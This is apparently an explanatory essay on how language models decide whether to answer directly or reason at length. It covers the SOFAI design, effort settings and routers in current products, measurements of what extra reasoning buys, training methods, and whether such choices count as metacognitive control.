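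Recognising that a problem is difficult is sometimes much easier than solving it. Most people know immediately that they can't work out the square root of 19,163 in their heads. Kahneman's point applies better to problems that look easy, because someone who thinks the ball obviously costs 10 cents sees no reason to ask for help.

Language models can now answer directly or reason at length, but unlike people, they may still lack a way to choose between the two. Liu and colleagues note that researchers often consider metacognition missing from current AI. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, argue that machines need metacognition to be wise as well as clever. They think wisdom depends heavily on managing one's own strategies, including recognising the limits of one's knowledge. A model's confidence gives some indication of when it is wrong, but this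 helps only if it affects what the model does next.

### A separate module for deciding

One option is to build the control as a separate program. Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*, proposed a design of this kind called SOFAI, short for "slow and fast AI". Francesca Rossi of IBM was part of the group. The system handles a problem as follows:

1. A fast solver proposes an answer and says how confident it is. It relies on past experience and takes the same time however large the problem is.
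2. A metacognitive module makes a quick check. It accepts the answer if confidence is high enough for the reward at stake, or if too little time or memory remains to continue.
3. Otherwise, the module looks more carefully at how well the solvers did on this task before and how much time and memory they used.
4. The module runs a slow solver only if the expected extra reward is greater than the expected cost.
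5. In the background, another program records the results for use in later decisions.

As in Kahneman's account, the fast answer stands unless something intervenes. The quick check also partly avoids De Neys's problem of having to deliberate about whether to deliberate. The designers don't assume the slow solver is always better, and they expect fast solvers to take over some tasks as the system gains experience.

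The careful assessment needs good records, though. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues assumed that the system had enough experience with exactly the same problem. That may be realistic for a program that repeatedly finds its way across one grid, but a chatbot constantly gets questions it has never seen. It would have to decide which old questions resemble the new one, and it could match the bat-and-ball problem to easier problems that look much like it.

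The 2021 paper described the design but did not test it. In *Fast and Slow Planning* (2023), Fabiano, Horesh and colleagues built a version for planning problems. It solved a wider range of them than leading planning programs, with what the researchers considered an acceptable trade-off between time and accuracy. *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (2025) uses an ordinary language model as the fast solver and a reasoning model as the slow one. The success of this arrangement shows that control is useful, but not that either model has it, because the module decides when to use the slow solver.

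### Working out one decision

The rule in the fourth step is easy to apply if the numbers are known. Suppose a right answer is worth 10 units and a wrong one nothing. A model has a 0.70 chance of being right if it answers now and a 0.85 chance if it thinks first. The expected gain from thinking is:

(0.85 − 0.70) × 10 = 1.5

Thinking is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than 1.5 units, whether the cost is money, delay or both.

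However, the model has to estimate its 0.70 chance of being right without more thinking, and that estimate may be wrong. The table shows what happens if the model estimates this chance incorrectly but correctly estimates that thinking would raise it to 0.85.

| Estimated chance of being right now | Apparent gain | If thinking costs 1 unit | If thinking costs 2 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (too low) | 2.5 | Thinks, correctly | Thinks, and loses 0.5 on average |
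| 0.70 (accurate) | 1.5 | Thinks, correctly | Answers now, correctly |
| 0.80 (too high) | 0.5 | Answers now, and loses 0.5 on average | Answers now, correctly |

An overconfident model stops too early and an underconfident one wastes effort. But some errors do no harm, because they don't change the decision.

An accurate average can hide differences between questions that matter for deciding when to think. Suppose that, without thinking, a model is certain to get 70% of questions right and 30% wrong, and that thinking corrects half of its mistakes. Thinking about every question would raise its accuracy from 0.70 to 0.85. If each correct answer earns 10 units and thinking subtracts 2, a model that can't tell the questions apart should never think, because it earns 7 units per question without thinking and 8.5 − 2 = 6.5 with it. A model that can tell them apart should think only about the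 questions it would get wrong. Thinking gains an average of 5 units on each of those, before subtracting 2, so the model earns 7 + 0.3 × (5 − 2) = 7.9 units per question. To decide when to think, a model therefore needs metacognitive sensitivity as well as good calibration.

The other estimate, 0.85, matters just as much, because doubt is a reason to think longer only if thinking is likely to resolve it. If a model is unsure when a minor poet was born, thinking might raise its chance of being right only from 0.70 to 0.71.

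### Who decides in current products

In most current products, the user or a programmer chooses an effort setting. Anthropic's *Effort*, a guide for programmers, lists five levels for the newest Claude models: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Claude app users can choose a level from an effort menu. OpenAI and the developers of several open models offer similar settings, but the defaults differ, and only some let the user turn reasoning off.

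| Model | Default effort | Can the user turn reasoning off? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | High | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | No |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Medium | Yes, except at the two highest levels |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Medium | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Medium | Yes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Max | No |
| GLM-5.3 | Max | No |

The last two are open models, and their settings are as listed by Tinfoil, which hosts such models. Since Gemini 3, Google has offered a "thinking level", which Basu Mallick and Schmid (2025) described in *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* as a control on the maximum depth of reasoning. Google Cloud applies the setting to Gemini 3 and later models, which would include Gemini 4. By default, the level is set to high and Gemini 3 models adjust their thinking to the request.

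The effort setting influences how much a model thinks, but the model makes the final choice for each request. Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and says Claude skips thinking on simple tasks at low effort and almost always thinks at high effort. OpenAI's models also use fewer tokens on simpler tasks, and OpenAI says the number of reasoning tokens ranges from a few hundred to tens of thousands.

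Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that users can't turn thinking off on Fable 5.2 or Opus 5.5, but that these models may skip it on a simple request. The model therefore decides whether to answer directly, though users can influence the decision, for instance by adding "Answer directly without deliberating" to a message. People also think more or less depending on instructions and deadlines, so outside influence alone doesn't make the model's decision unlike a human one.

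A separate program called a router can also make the choice, by sending each question to a fast or a slow process. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with a router that chose between a quick model and a reasoning model. The router malfunctioned on the first day, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this had made GPT-5 seem much less intelligent. The same models can therefore seem better or worse depending on how well the router chooses between them.

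### How well a router chooses

*Cognitive Decision Routing in Large Language Models* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a router based on Kahneman's work. It scores each question on four features: how well the given information predicts the answer, how many fields the question covers, how many people it affects and how uncertain the model is. Questions that score below a threshold get a fast answer, and the rest get slow reasoning. The router adjusts the threshold by comparing the recent accuracy of fast and slow answers.

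| Method | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 72.3% | 145 |
| Slow only when confidence is low | 75.1% | 234 |
| Always slow | 78.9% | 342 |
| Router using all four features | 81.4% | 226 |

In hindsight, the router sent 87.3% of questions to the appropriate mode. It sent 8.2% to slow reasoning unnecessarily and 4.5% to fast answering when they needed more thought.

The router beat a method that always reasoned slowly, while using about a third fewer tokens, but its choices about when to reason slowly may not be the only reason. Its slow process broke a question into parts, assessed each one separately and then combined them, while the always-slow method used an ordinary chain of thought. To isolate the benefit of routing, the researchers would have had to use the same slow process in both.

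Using low confidence to trigger slow reasoning is the method closest to how a weak feeling of rightness is supposed to work in people. Its token use suggests that about 45% of questions got slow reasoning. Choosing that 45% at random would give an accuracy of roughly 72.3 + 0.45 × 6.6 = 75.3%, almost exactly what the method achieved. So in this test, the model's confidence seems to have been little better than chance at identifying the questions on which slow reasoning would help.

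Du and colleagues also point out that some questions turn out to be complicated only after someone starts working on them. A model that decides whether to think longer as it works can in principle respond to this, but a router that chooses beforehand can't.

### What extra reasoning buys

Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, measured when longer reasoning was worth the extra tokens, using 151 sets of results from seven benchmarks. They compared reasoning models with models that didn't reason and calculated a score:

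score = gain in accuracy (percentage points) ÷ (tokens with reasoning ÷ tokens without)

If reasoning raises accuracy by 5 points and takes five times as many tokens, the score is 1, which the researchers treat as breaking even. That threshold is only a convention, since a hospital might be willing to use far more tokens for an extra point of accuracy than a company that sorts emails.

Models using reasoning scored well on competition mathematics and programming, where each step depends on earlier ones. They scored poorly on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test that mostly requires knowledge, presumably because reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned. A model that always thought longer about harder questions would therefore waste effort on many of them.

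The researchers also compared effort settings within the same model. The table shows some of their results. Dividing each change in accuracy by their score for moving to the higher setting gives the increase in tokens.

| Model and change in effort | Test | Increase in tokens | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, medium to xhigh | Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 2.3 times | +2.3 points |
| GPT-5.2, medium to xhigh | Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 5.9 times | +1.5 points |
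| GPT-5.2, medium to xhigh | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 3.3 times | −0.5 points |
| GPT-5.5, high to xhigh | Science (GPQA Diamond) | 1.7 times | +0.3 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high to max | Science (GPQA Diamond) | 2.7 times | −1.7 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high to max | Expert questions (HLE) | 1.6 times | +2.4 points |

The two drops in accuracy may be due to chance. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so 1.7 points is about three questions. The evidence for diminishing returns from extra effort is much stronger, because the gains were small in every comparison even though token use rose substantially. Developers give similar advice. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 has most of its capability at high effort and that max often brings "only a small gain" over xhigh. OpenAI recommends xhigh only when a customer's own tests show a clear benefit.

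In the median run with reasoning, 94.7% of the total cost went to reasoning that the user may never see.

### Overthinking and underthinking

These averages don't show whether a model thinks longer about the right questions. In December 2024 Xingyu Chen and colleagues reported that an early reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, produced 13 solutions when asked for 2 + 3. The later examples of a model writing at length about 2 + 2, or getting lost in a maze without walls, suggest this was not an isolated case. By the rule in the worked example, a model that is already certain to be right should not think further.

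A model can also abandon an approach too soon. In 2025 Yue Wang and colleagues found that early reasoning models often switched away from a promising approach before working it through. Most of the wrong answers they examined contained at least one approach that could have led to the right answer. Yet the models wrote more when they were wrong, so a chain of thought can be too long overall while each idea in it is underdeveloped. Penalising the words that introduce a change of approach improved accuracy without retraining.

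Forcing a model to be brief is not a good general solution. In *Thinking with Reasoning Skills*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested one method that gives a model a token budget and another that asks for very terse drafts. Both made GPT-OSS-120B less accurate on problems where it normally wrote more than 10,000 tokens, so the model evidently needed at least some of that reasoning.

Zhao and colleagues had more success with a library of short cards, which a language model wrote for each of 93,000 solved problems. Each card describes when a technique applies and which mistakes to avoid. When a model got a new mathematics problem, software added the most relevant card to the prompt. One of ByteDance's Doubao models then used 1,411 tokens on average instead of 3,453, while its accuracy hardly changed (94.9% compared with 95.1%). The savings were less reliable elsewhere. On a separate set of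 competition problems, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 8.6% more with the cards.

This resembles how practice speeds up slow thinking in people. The model saves effort because it has a better approach to the problem, not because it has become better at judging when to stop.

### Training a model to choose

Developers can also train a model to decide how long to reason. Hanna and Corrado showed that reinforcement learning favours thinking only when the improvement outweighs the delay, so one approach is to subtract a small penalty from the reward for each token. Suppose a correct answer adds 10 units of reward and each token subtracts 0.001. If thinking raises the chance of success on a question from 0.70 to 0.85, a chain of thought is worthwhile only if it has fewer than 1,500 tokens. The model never has to calculate this limit, because training favours the responses with the highest reward after the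 penalty.

In 2025 Jiajie Zhang and colleagues at Tsinghua University trained models to choose between writing a chain of thought and going straight to the solution. They gave the models a small bonus for skipping the chain, but discouraged skipping on problems where it lowered accuracy. On three sets of mathematics problems, a small model's responses became 53% shorter on average, and its accuracy rose by about 2.4 percentage points.

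The result shows that models can learn when to think longer on a familiar type of problem, but not that they would recognise an unfamiliar problem that needs more thought. A model trained to answer short arithmetic questions directly might do the same with a short trick question. The training also builds in the developer's view of how much a correct answer matters, which may suit a homework question better than a medical one.

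### Whether learned stopping counts as metacognitive control

People may learn when to deliberate in much the same way as such a model does, as both Braem and colleagues and Leibo and colleagues have suggested. A student who has lost marks on trick questions, for example, may start checking every answer that comes too easily. If that counts as metacognition, the model's policy can't be dismissed as only a habit just because the model learned it through training.

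Whether a model's decision to think longer is metacognitive depends on what triggers it. In Nelson and Narens's framework, control has to act on information from monitoring. One model might reason at length whenever a question contains an equation, and another when it is undecided between several answers. They might be equally good at choosing when to think longer on an ordinary test, but only the second uses information about its own thinking.

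A model might reason longer because a question is hard for it or because the question looks hard. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by changing what the model knows. They could teach it to answer a set of difficult equations directly, without rewarding shorter reasoning, and then measure how long it reasons about them. If its reasoning becomes shorter, its choice probably depends on its own ability. If it still reasons at length about equations it can now answer immediately, it is probably responding to how they look.

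Existing evidence suggests that the link between monitoring and control is weak. Liu and colleagues describe work in which a model's internal activity contained information about a task's difficulty, but the model often failed to adjust its behaviour. In another experiment, a probe, an outside program that read a model's internal activity, improved decisions about when to use a tool, such as a search engine, by acting on a signal that the model had not acted on itself. Liu and colleagues also report that language models are poor at dividing limited effort between problems, estimating what more effort would achieve, and deciding whether to persist or move on.

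Overconfidence also led to poor decisions when models worked as agents on tasks with many steps. This resembles the situation Kahneman had in mind, because an agent that overestimates its chance of success has little reason to think again or ask a human for help.
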